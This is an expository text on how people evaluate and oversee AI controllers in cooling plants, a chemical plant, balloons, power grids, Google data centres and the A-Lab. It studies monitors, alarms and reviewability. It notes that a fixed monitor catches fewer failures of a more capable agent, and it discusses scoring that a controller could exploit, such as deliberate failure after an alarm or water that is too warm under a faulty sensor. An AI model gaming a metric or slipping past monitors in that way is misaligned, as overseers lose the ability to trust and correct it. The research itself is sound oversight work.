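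The engineers regularly compared the two controllers' choices, which gave them specific differences to investigate. In one case, the rules kept the condenser water at a fixed setpoint, while BCOOLER tended to make it colder. This took more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. An engineer can follow that trade-off once someone points it out, so the decision reached the second level.

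The engineers also tested the networks' predictions directly, because early versions had a defect that ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal. The rule-based controller had used many of the same settings throughout the training data, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load alone, but such a network was useless for choosing between settings. To detect this, the engineers used relationships they already knew. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kilowatts) of cooling, but less at 800 tons. They changed the number of chillers in the network's input and checked whether its prediction moved in the right direction. A few dozen such relationships became the main test for deciding whether to deploy a new network.

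This method lets people use their knowledge of the plant without judging each decision. It can show that a network has learned familiar physics incorrectly, but it cannot confirm relationships that the engineers do not yet know. Some of the most surprising decisions might come from those relationships.

### Constraints that managers recognised but could not list

BCOOLER had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a constraint, but could not list every constraint beforehand. The managers had never needed to do so, and some constraints were complicated. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, combined through several layers of minimums and maximums.

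The first lists of constraints were often too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. At other times the comparison showed that they had stopped BCOOLER from doing something sensible that the rule-based controller had done. The engineers worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

These signs reveal an excessive constraint but not a missing one. If a constraint is missing, the controller keeps running, and people learn of the omission only if someone notices that the plant is in a bad state. Google's two-layer verification has the same weakness, because checking an action against two lists does not help if the relevant constraint is on neither.

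The managers can recognise violations, which is a reason to keep people involved, but mainly for judging the state of the plant. Someone who can see that a room is too humid may not know which of a dozen settings will make it humid tomorrow. Luo and colleagues based their finding that managers recognise violations on their experience of working with them. They did not measure how many violations the managers would catch, or how quickly.

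People could switch BCOOLER off over a concern they had not written down as a constraint. The rules ran the plant by default, and BCOOLER could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The developers or Trane could also turn it off if they felt uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

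### Two sensors that disagree

Recognising a violation also depends on accurate readings. In the trials, a sensor on each chiller measured the temperature of the water leaving it, and a master sensor measured the temperature of the water supplied to the buildings. The supply limit was 45°F (7.2°C) at the master sensor. In one case, the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, although both measured nearly the same water. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F.

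Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, because a setting of 45°F would have made the water colder than necessary by the master sensor's reading. That is correct if the chiller's sensor is the faulty one. If the master sensor is faulty, the same setting breaks the limit. The two possibilities look like this, assuming that only one sensor is wrong:

| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F too high | Master sensor reads 2°F too low |
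|---|---|---|
| Readings with the chiller set to 47°F | Chiller 47°F, master 45°F | Chiller 47°F, master 45°F |
| True water temperature at that setting | 45°F, within the limit | 47°F, over the limit |
| True water temperature if the chiller is set to 45°F | 43°F, colder than necessary | 45°F, exactly at the limit |

The chiller sensor read 47 degrees and the master sensor read 45 for the same temperature, so the chiller sensor's error was 2 degrees higher than the master sensor's. Both sensors could have been wrong, so the two readings don't establish the true temperature. More readings from the same sensors would confirm the difference between their errors without showing which sensor was wrong.

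An operator who knows only the readings is therefore at the fourth level, where even the results don't show whether the decision was good. Overriding the setting wastes energy if the chiller's sensor is wrong, and accepting it breaks the limit if the master sensor is wrong. An accurate third thermometer would show which one is wrong and move the decision to the second level. The engineers recalibrated some chiller sensors during the trials, which made the readings jump. This suggests that those sensors had been wrong then, but it does not show that they always were.

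BCOOLER was scored on energy use, and its temperature limit applied to the master sensor's reading, whether or not that reading was right. If the sensor read low, BCOOLER could save energy with water that was too warm. This is an ordinary version of the SmartVault problem, in which a plan can score well because of a misleading measurement. A 2°F difference is unlikely to seriously damage a building, but the same uncertainty about which sensor is right could matter much more if the limit protected a chemical reactor.

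### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant when the trials began, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene from substances that boil at similar temperatures. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady, and heating the column with as much waste heat as possible saves steam. Rain or a sudden change in temperature can upset this balance. Conventional automation had not handled these disturbances well enough, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

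Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, used a simulator to train a reinforcement-learning controller for the valves. The company then checked it against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data (Yokogawa, 2022). In the live check, it also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that for six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. They had already been adjusting these valves by hand, which may explain why the advice was less of a burden than at Google.

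If the engineers found a controller's behaviour hard to explain, or its energy benefit unclear, they sent the controller back for more training. Christiano and those who share his view recommend much the same for plans that are hard to check. This practice may have reduced the savings, but nobody has measured by how much.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022 the controller ran the column for 840 hours, and all the product met its specification. Even after six months of advice, it surprised operators. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the run from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. No one took over manually during the run, so the controller must have stayed on each time.

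The operators could stop the controller, but some called to ask first. As far as anyone has reported, every call was a false alarm. The operators were worried because the valve movements were unfamiliar, so a harmful movement might have prompted the same call. They became comfortable after seeing the column run well, so their trust at first rested on results, which is the third level. Staff now say they learn new know-how by watching the controller, which suggests that some of its unfamiliar movements have since reached the second level.

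The controller stayed in use after the test. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year, in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. The figure does not describe the whole plant. By 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager quoted by Control Global in an article produced with Yokogawa's support. The controller works within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and automatic safety interlocks remain active.

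In its 2023 announcement, the company listed as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant had been modified during a maintenance shutdown. On its later interview page, however, the company said that a new version, with higher stability, began operating after the shutdown in April 2022. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which makes it less certain how well the original model coped with a changed plant. The long record of operation still shows that the controller was useful.

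The only count of interventions in these accounts is zero takeovers in 35 days. To estimate how well operators can tell harmful decisions from harmless ones, we would need to know how often they intervened over a longer period and how many of those interventions were justified.

### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a company that used balloons to provide internet access, had a simpler set of actions to review. A balloon in the stratosphere can only control its height, so it steers by finding a height where the wind blows the right way. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* that choosing this height is difficult because forecasts contain errors and wind measurements are sparse.

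Loon and Google researchers trained a controller on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight and added a separate safety layer. In July 2019 they flew it above Peru, near a balloon that used StationSeeker, the system Loon's engineers had refined over many years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target. The team then flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for nearly 3,000 flight hours across 39 days, trying to stay within 50 km of a fixed point. Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the learned controller stayed in range more often than the older system and used less power.

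Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, had thought that a learned system might fly more roughly than a hand-designed one, but its path was smoother. StationSeeker, the hand-designed controller, headed quickly for the target, often overshot and had to turn back. The learned controller stayed somewhere inside the 50 km circle and moved as little as possible. Someone watching for an hour might have thought it was failing to approach the target.

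Engineers could understand the strategy after watching whole flights, so it belongs at the second level, but they would have learned much less from a single command to rise or descend. They also had good measures of what they cared about, because they could compare each balloon's distance from the target and its power use. If a balloon drifted out of range, it could use the power it had saved to manoeuvre back. Loon soon moved the learned controller into normal operations and kept it as part of the navigation system until the company closed in 2021.

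## Power grids, factories and computing clusters: dispatch and scheduling by learned systems

Opening one switch in a power grid can change the flow on lines far away, whereas a command to a balloon affects mainly that balloon. Learned controllers that choose such switches have mostly run on simulated grids. In real control rooms, the software proposes changes and people decide whether to make them. Deployment is further along in computing clusters, where by May 2025 a scheduling rule that an AI system discovered had been running in Google's data centres for over a year.

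### Why a switching plan is hard to judge

Operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at substations, so that some of the power takes another route. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes this as the most common remedy at TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator. Paying power stations to change their output, known as redispatch, costs more and takes longer, because operators have to contact outside companies and wait for answers.

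Operators cannot send power down a route of their choice. It spreads over all the available routes according to their impedance, which is their opposition to the flow. Suppose that station A produces 200 megawatts and station B produces 100, all for one town, and that three identical lines connect A, B and the town in a triangle. The line from B to the town can carry only 120 megawatts. An operator can relieve it by opening the line between A and B:

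| Line | Flow with all lines in use | Flow with A–B open |
|---|---|---|
| A to the town | 167 MW | 200 MW |
| B to the town | 133 MW, over the limit | 100 MW |
| A to B | 33 MW | 0 MW |

The operator has relieved an overload by disconnecting a different line, which was working properly and carried little power. The line from A to the town must now carry another 33 megawatts, and each station depends on a single line. Grid operators normally apply the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one component. Neither layout of this small grid meets the standard, but a real plan normally has to, and it must also suit the demand expected over the next few hours.

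An engineer can do the calculations for three lines by hand. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review by Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, notes that manual methods get harder once a plan involves two or three switching actions. One simulated grid used in a 2021 competition offered more than 70,000 switching actions at each step, or about five billion sequences of two actions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, gives this rapid growth in options as the reason grid operators still leave most of the potential of switching unused, even though it costs far less than redispatch.

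### Learning to run a simulated grid

The French grid operator RTE and its partners have held competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which teams submit controllers for a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2021 edition, which attracted 100 participants. Each controller had to run about a third of a standard test network through 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes.

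Demand and generation varied during the week, and renewable sources supplied up to 20% of the energy. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, such as 15 minutes, it disconnected automatically, which could overload other lines. A built-in opponent also disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent failed the week as soon as some customers lost power.

The agents could disconnect and reconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside one substation per step, or pay to change the output of power stations. They could test an action on the simulated grid before choosing it, but they did not know future demand or weather, or the opponent's next move.

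The winning agent, Xd_silly, used a neural network to predict quickly how a switching action would change the spare capacity on each line. It used these predictions to search through sequences of up to four actions, then tested the best sequences in the simulator. The first action in a sequence may bring little benefit by itself, as when Google's cooling controller turned down a chiller before speeding up the fans. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, picked one action at a time from its designers' list of actions known to work well. Both agents drew on actions that the winner of the 2020 competition had learned.

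Each agent kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks, and seven of each agent's eight failures fell in the same weeks. Many of the failures came shortly after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. In one January week, SupremaciaChina failed after a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agent seemed to lack direction. Xd_silly got through the same point with four actions, which also departed from the normal layout. Its sequence looked clever and SupremaciaChina's looked aimless because of how each ended.

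The competition showed that searching several steps ahead helped, at least in a simulation whose rules the agents could consult. It ranked the agents only against each other, so it does not show that they were better than human operators. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the team that came third in 2021 won the 2022 competition with a refined version of its agent, which plans ahead using the search method of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

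### Raising the alarm before a blackout

The 2021 edition also tested whether an agent could warn a person early enough for them to take over. Marot and colleagues wanted to spare operators from watching every action, which people may be unable to do for long. An alarm at every difficulty would defeat that purpose, so each agent had a limited "attention budget". Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent therefore needed 16 hours to recover the unit used by one alarm.

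The alarm also had to name the part of the grid in danger, out of three regions, and to come between 60 and 10 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues considered 35 minutes ideal for an operator to study the problem and act. If t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, the published score for a valid alarm is

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × F,

where F is 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a week without a blackout scored 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

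| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Total score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

For six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agents raised an alarm only ten minutes beforehand, which was too late. For the other, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes ahead and then had no budget left for another. Some of the well-timed alarms were partly luck, because the agents would probably have kept raising alarms if they had not run out of budget.

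The agents were worse at locating the trouble. The scores Marot and colleagues list for individual weeks fit the formula only if the fraction is squared. On that reading, eight of the nine valid alarms before blackouts gave the wrong region. An operator who trusted one of those eight would have started by studying the wrong part of the grid, with perhaps half an hour left.

Most alarms were also not followed by a blackout. Xd_silly ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, so at its average rate it raised roughly 80 alarms. If each of the five blackouts it predicted had one valid alarm, about one alarm in 16 was followed by a blackout in the required period. An operator who answered every alarm would usually have found that the agent could cope by itself. This is the same base-rate problem as before, but with the agent raising the alarm instead of the operator.

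Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet, but they found it reassuring that no agent seemed to fail deliberately after raising an alarm. An agent could have exploited the scoring this way, because a perfectly timed alarm before a blackout earned the same 100 points as avoiding the blackout, although an early failure also lowered the larger part of the score.

### When a better agent is harder to monitor

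A smaller experiment by Marot and colleagues bears directly on the claim that a better controller's remaining mistakes are harder to see. They attached the same alarm rule to two agents, one that did nothing and one that searched for remedies by simulation. The rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. Both agents failed in all 24 test months, so the rule had 24 failures to predict for each.

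The rule gave a valid alarm for 14 of the passive agent's failures but only 10 of the active agent's. The researchers then improved the rule by having it also simulate the loss of each line that the opponent might attack and warn of any resulting overload. The improved rule gave a valid alarm for 21 of the passive agent's failures and 13 of the active agent's.

When an agent does nothing, an overload with a line already out almost always leads to a blackout, so it is easy to tell when to raise an alarm. The active agent resolved many such overloads, so the rule wasted its limited budget of alarms on them. The remaining failures had more complicated causes, which the rule often missed. The same monitor was therefore less effective with a more capable agent, and improving the monitor helped less.

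The monitor in this experiment was a short rule rather than a person, and it did not use the agent's plan. An operator who could see the plan might have done better. Some failures were also missed because the budget was limited, rather than because the monitor could not recognise danger. The experiment is still one of the few in which researchers kept the monitor the same and changed only the quality of the controller.

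An alarm of this kind also depends on the agent detecting its own difficulty. Xd_silly raised an alarm when its search found no way to relieve an overload. If the search had found a remedy that looked good because of an error in the simulator, the agent would not have raised an alarm. The competition could hardly reveal this weakness, because the agents tested their actions on the same simulated grid they were running. A model of a real grid may have the wrong limit for a line or omit a power station that has started up without notice.

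### How TenneT's operators check a proposal

Something like the last of these happened while Koster was observing a TenneT control room. Its operators run a regional network at 110 and 150 kilovolts and can consult GridOptions, an AI-based tool that proposes switching plans for the same day or the next. Koster observed eight operators over the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. Two were senior operators, who handle the more difficult overloads, and two were regular operators, who mostly coordinate maintenance.

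In the case that Koster describes in most detail, an operator dealt with an overload on the live grid:

1. A line rose to 110% of its limit. The operator decided to keep watching it and looked for nearby equipment that could take some of the load, then opened the forecast and found that it showed no overload.
2. At 120%, the operator devised two ways of rerouting the power and tested both in the control system's simulator. Neither solved the problem.
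3. Redispatch would have taken too long, and shutting down a power station seemed too risky.
4. The operator considered isolating a section of the grid. A simulation showed that this would remove the overload, but that the grid would no longer meet the N-1 standard. The operator accepted the risk and had a colleague carry out the switching.
5. With the line safe for the moment, the operator arranged for two producers to reduce their output.
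6. The operator then looked for the cause, and found a plant producing 70 megawatts although its schedule said zero.

The operator refused the two rerouting plans because they did not work in simulation, and accepted the isolation knowing its flaws. The operator could make these judgements because each plan was simple and its effects were visible almost at once. A plan of six switching actions for tomorrow afternoon would be much harder to check.

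GridOptions would probably have helped little with this overload. It uses the same forecasts that had failed to show the problem, and these run only every one to three hours. The operators know the forecasts can be wrong, and they compare them with live measurements, market prices, maintenance plans and the weather before acting. Koster found that they wanted to verify both the software's output and their own choice because they were responsible for the result. This checking takes time, during which the line may remain overloaded.

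When operators do consult GridOptions, they compare its plans with their own judgement. Koster found that they could not ask the tool to change a plan, focus on one region or explain why a problem would occur. Koster's proposed redesign would let them request changes and choose a region, and would show how well each plan performed as new forecasts arrived. An operator who could follow a plan for several hours before needing it would have some evidence of its quality, even without understanding every switching action.

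GridOptions is also designed to favour simple plans. Besides reducing the load on the lines, it looks for plans with few switching times, few changes and a layout close to the present one. It offers several plans that balance these aims differently, because no single plan is best on all of them. Favouring simplicity makes the proposals easier to review but excludes some plans that would relieve the lines further. Engineers can thus partly limit how strange a controller's decisions are.

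Koster's observations covered only two half-shifts, so they can show how operators check proposals but not how often they accept them. In a separate evaluation, all of the tool's users carried out tasks with it, answered questionnaires and rated it highly on almost every measure. These ratings mean that operators are willing to use the tool. To find out whether they would catch a bad plan, researchers would have to include bad plans in the test and count how many the operators rejected.

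Other grid companies are at a similar stage. NESO found partly developed switching tools in operation at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. But it judged that the tools were still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that none could yet handle limits on heat, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. Only a handful of the operators had begun to use machine learning for this.

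### What happens when many players have AI tools

An operator at TenneT reviews plans for TenneT's own network, but other companies decide how much power to produce and consume. Those companies may adopt AI tools too, and a decision that suits one of them may cause trouble for the rest. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues studied this possibility in the RAND simulation mentioned earlier, adapting a mathematical game that other researchers had designed for coordinating a grid (*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, 2025).

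The players in the game are generators, which choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers and choose how much to consume. Each generator's payoff falls with its production costs, and each aggregator's rises with consumption. Every player's payoff also falls by a penalty of λ × |D|, where D is the difference between total demand, including line losses, and total generation, and λ is a number large enough to make the penalty matter. The performance of the whole grid is the aggregators' total benefit minus the generators' total cost and the penalty.

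In each round, the simulation picks one player at random. Unless a communication failure has cut that player off, the player chooses a new action a with probability proportional to exp(T × u(a)), where u(a) is the player's payoff from a. The higher T is, the more often the player chooses the best action, but there is always some chance of a bad one.

Tapia and colleagues represented an AI tool as a wider choice of actions. Players with the tool could choose any permitted amount of power, while players without it could choose only amounts close to their current one. They gave the tool to between one and twelve players of each type and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting.

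With one AI-equipped player of each type, the grid improved slowly and steadily. With a few more (the paper gives both three and six), it reached a good result sooner and mostly stayed there. As the number rose further, the grid improved faster still, but more of the simulations then dropped to a much worse state and did not recover. On a scale where the best result was close to zero, the average final score with one AI-equipped player of each type was about −15,000, and the bad state scored around −4.5 million.

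The drop comes from rare mistakes. Suppose a generator is producing 100 megawatts and can move only to 90 or 110. Its worst mistake is 10 megawatts, which the next player can probably make up for. If it can choose anything from 0 to 300, its worst mistake is 200 megawatts. Players that can move only in small steps cannot quickly correct a mistake that large, and the other AI-equipped players may also make large mistakes. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI-equipped players to small steps too, the simulations settled at about −970,000, which was far better than the bad state but worse than the result with a few unrestricted players.

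In RAND's summary for general readers, operators without AI tools struggle to understand the actions of operators who have them. The game does not model this difficulty, because its players do not try to understand each other. It therefore provides little evidence about human review, and it supports limiting the size of a controller's actions more than having people approve them, although Tapia and colleagues recommend both. Letting players decide faster, communicate more reliably or choose the best action more often did not cause the same decline.

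The result is also fragile. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original game's results, and some of their simulations dropped to the bad state even without AI tools. The game includes no overloaded lines, spreading blackouts or learning. They present the paper as exploratory and limit its conclusions to this one algorithm. The result is still a reason to test several controllers together before connecting them to a grid, since a trial with one controller would not reveal this kind of problem.

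### A scheduling rule that engineers can read

Google avoided part of the review problem by having AI write a scheduling rule rather than make each decision. Its data centres use a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so when a machine runs out of one, whatever is left of the other is stranded.

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best on an automatic test. For Borg, the program was a short formula for ranking machines, and the test was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same fraction for memory. The formula that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

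−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg assigns the job to the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, three machines might compare as follows:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

Machine 2 scores worst because the job would use half its free cores but only an eighth of its free memory. The last two terms of the formula add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses both resources in proportion. The first two terms favour machines with more room, so machine 3 beats machine 1.

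The engineers tested the formula in the simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Live measurements agreed with the simulation. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise be stranded.

Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. It reports that the formula performed better, though not by how much, and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can find out why a job went to machine 3 by working through the formula with a calculator. If the rule works badly when a job needs almost no memory, the engineer can see that c/m becomes very large and change that term.

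An engineer can read the rule and still not know whether it is a good one. Someone who preferred to pack machines tightly would have chosen machine 1 in the example, and nothing in the formula shows that this would strand more capacity over a month. Google needed the simulator and live measurements to establish that. In terms of the four levels of evaluability, people can work out each decision themselves, but they accept the rule as an improvement only after seeing results.

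Mistakes also do limited damage, because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and large enough for the job. A poor choice wastes capacity but does not put a job where it cannot run. Google could also evaluate the rule on detailed records of real workloads. This is harder for a power grid, where a different switching plan might have led to events that no record contains.

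Factories often use short priority rules too, such as starting with the order that is due first. An AI system could search for a better rule in a simulated factory, and a supervisor could still see why one order went ahead of another. How well the rule worked would depend on how closely the simulation matched the real factory. The Darmstadt heating policy lost most of its simulated advantage in live operation, and a more readable policy trained in the same simulator could have had the same problem.

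## Autonomous laboratories and their disputed results

Google could judge its scheduling rule by measuring how much computing capacity it recovered. An autonomous laboratory is harder to judge because software both chooses the experiments and decides whether they worked. Outside chemists were impressed by the robots at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, but argued that its software had misread most of the results.

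### The experimental loop

In an autonomous or "self-driving" laboratory, software predicts results and proposes experiments, and machines carry them out, according to NC State University's *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025). After each round, the software uses the new results to choose what to try next. This loop resembles an industrial controller's, except that each action is an experiment and a cycle takes hours.

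The A-Lab makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders, called precursors. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how it tested 353 recipes in 17 days. That is one recipe about every 70 minutes, so chemists working in shifts could have looked at each one, but the loop did not require anyone to approve a recipe. People could have stepped in at six points:

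| Step | What happens at the A-Lab | What a reviewer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | People pick materials from a computed database | Whether chemists already know the material in another form |
| Propose a recipe | Models choose precursors and a temperature | How these powders react with each other |
| Run it | Robots weigh, mix, heat and grind | Whether the machines did what the recipe required |
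| Measure | An instrument records an X-ray pattern | Whether this measurement can tell the target from its rivals |
| Interpret | Software identifies the materials in the sample | Which known materials could give the same pattern |
| Choose again | An algorithm proposes a new recipe | Whether the earlier interpretations were right |

A model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five initial recipes based on known materials similar to the target. If none of them yields a product that is more than half target, a second algorithm takes over. It assumes that solids react two at a time, and it avoids intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the last reaction.

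One route to a calcium iron phosphate formed intermediates that left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom of energy to drive the last step. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. A chemist who had not thought of this route could still check it against the computed energies, so the decision was at the second level of evaluability.

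The last step in the table is harder to review. The A-Lab records every reaction between two solids that it infers from its samples, and skips recipes whose products it can predict from that record. This can cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80%. But if the software misidentifies a product, the mistake enters the record and may rule out recipes that nobody has tried. A chemist who saw only the next proposal would have no reason to suspect the mistake.

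### How the software reads a sample

The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. The instrument directs X-rays at the powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. Each crystalline material gives a characteristic set of peaks, and a mixture gives the peaks of all its ingredients at once. The software interprets them as follows:

1. It trains a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known materials that share its elements.
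2. It runs 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random. The material that most versions choose becomes the answer, and the share that choose it becomes the confidence.
3. A second program adjusts details of the proposed crystal structures, such as the spacing between atoms, until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. Crystallographers call this Rietveld refinement.
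4. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counts a success and stops working on that target.

The confidence in the second step measures how much the networks agree. All 100 had the same training, so they could agree on a wrong answer if the right one was missing from the simulated patterns. The refinement program is a separate check, but it starts from the materials the networks proposed. When its fit was poor, people analysed the sample by hand.

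### The claim and the critique

*Nature* first published the peer-reviewed article in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In that version, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds, a success rate of 71%. To their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis. They obtained two more targets by regrinding and reheating samples themselves, for a total of 43.

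Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the results on X. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's two leaders, replied on LinkedIn that December. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients, but conceded that a person could do a better refinement.

Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their co-authors then examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Their most common objection concerned the arrangement of atoms. Two metals such as magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions in an ordered crystal but share the same positions at random in a disordered one. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contains only ordered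 structures, so it can list an ordered version of a well-known disordered material as a new compound.

One of the compounds that people had reheated, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how the critics reasoned. The predicted ordered structure should give a peak at about 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has none. Chemists have long known a disordered series that runs from pure magnesium oxide to pure nickel oxide. The size of its repeating unit shrinks almost in proportion to the nickel content, from 4.214 to 4.172 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so nickel's share of the metal atoms was about

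(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26.

In the formula Mg₃NiO₄, a quarter of the metal atoms are nickel. The sample contained the right elements in the right proportions, but it was most likely a known material. Ceder's evidence about its composition could not settle whether it was new, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same amounts.

The A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 compounds as full successes, and the other seven made up less than half of their samples. Leeman and colleagues found these errors among the 36, with some compounds counted more than once:

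| Error | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound itself was already in the standard database of known crystals | 3 |

Only one of the 36 had none of these errors. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, but other chemists had already reported all three.

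One problem is that a program can improve its fit score without getting closer to the right structure. A common score, χ², adds up the squared differences between the measured and calculated patterns, each divided by the expected noise. Suppose that slightly wrong peak shapes add 2 to the score at each of 50 angles, while a missing peak adds 10 at each of 10 angles. Both add 100, but the peak shapes are a minor error, while the missing peak may mean that the structure is wrong. Leeman and colleagues argue that an expert also looks at the pattern itself, asks whether the chemistry is plausible, and compares the proposed material with known alternatives.

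For some samples, even an expert could not have told from the X-ray pattern which compound the A-Lab had made. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony have 50 and 51 of them, so swapping the two metals hardly changes the pattern. In another sample, the peak that would have distinguished a new compound from a known one lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10. With only those measurements, the results were at the fourth level, where people cannot judge a decision even after seeing what it produced. A different measurement could have moved them to an easier level.

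### The correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published an *Author Correction* in *Nature* more than two years after the article. They acknowledged that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty, and explained that they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Other scientists reviewed the new analysis. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63%, and the title no longer includes the word "novel".

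The two sides thus agree that the A-Lab did not show it had discovered dozens of new materials, but one counts 36 successes and the other counts three. (The critics' group of 36 is a different list.) Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. In the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues accept either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. They checked that a satisfactory fit was possible only with the target included. Leeman and colleagues want evidence of the predicted order, because properties such as magnetism and catalytic activity can depend on it.

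Szymanski and colleagues' criterion is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a composition can form at all. Someone who chose a target for its predicted magnetic properties would need Leeman and colleagues' criterion. For judging the quality of the fits, the reanalysis has the advantage of using the original measurements, though the people who did it were checking their own laboratory's work.

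### What the specialists needed

Leeman and colleagues did not have the original measurements, so they digitised the published plots. Where their software could not trace the measured points, they recovered them by adding the published fit to its published errors. They acknowledged that this gave poorer data and that their own fits were not definitive. They could still raise most of their objections from these data because they knew which familiar materials might form from the same ingredients. The original measurements mattered more later, when the A-Lab's team had to decide which successes to withdraw.

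The most common objection was that a disordered version of the target was already known. Specialists could also have raised this before the robots ran anything, because it depends on the target and not on the experiment. A crystallographer with the list of 58 targets might have flagged many of them, whereas checking the results meant interpreting hundreds of patterns. The team had screened its targets against several sources, but the screening did not catch disordered versions of the same materials. As with the constraints at the cooling plants, experts could recognise a problem that nobody had written into the software.

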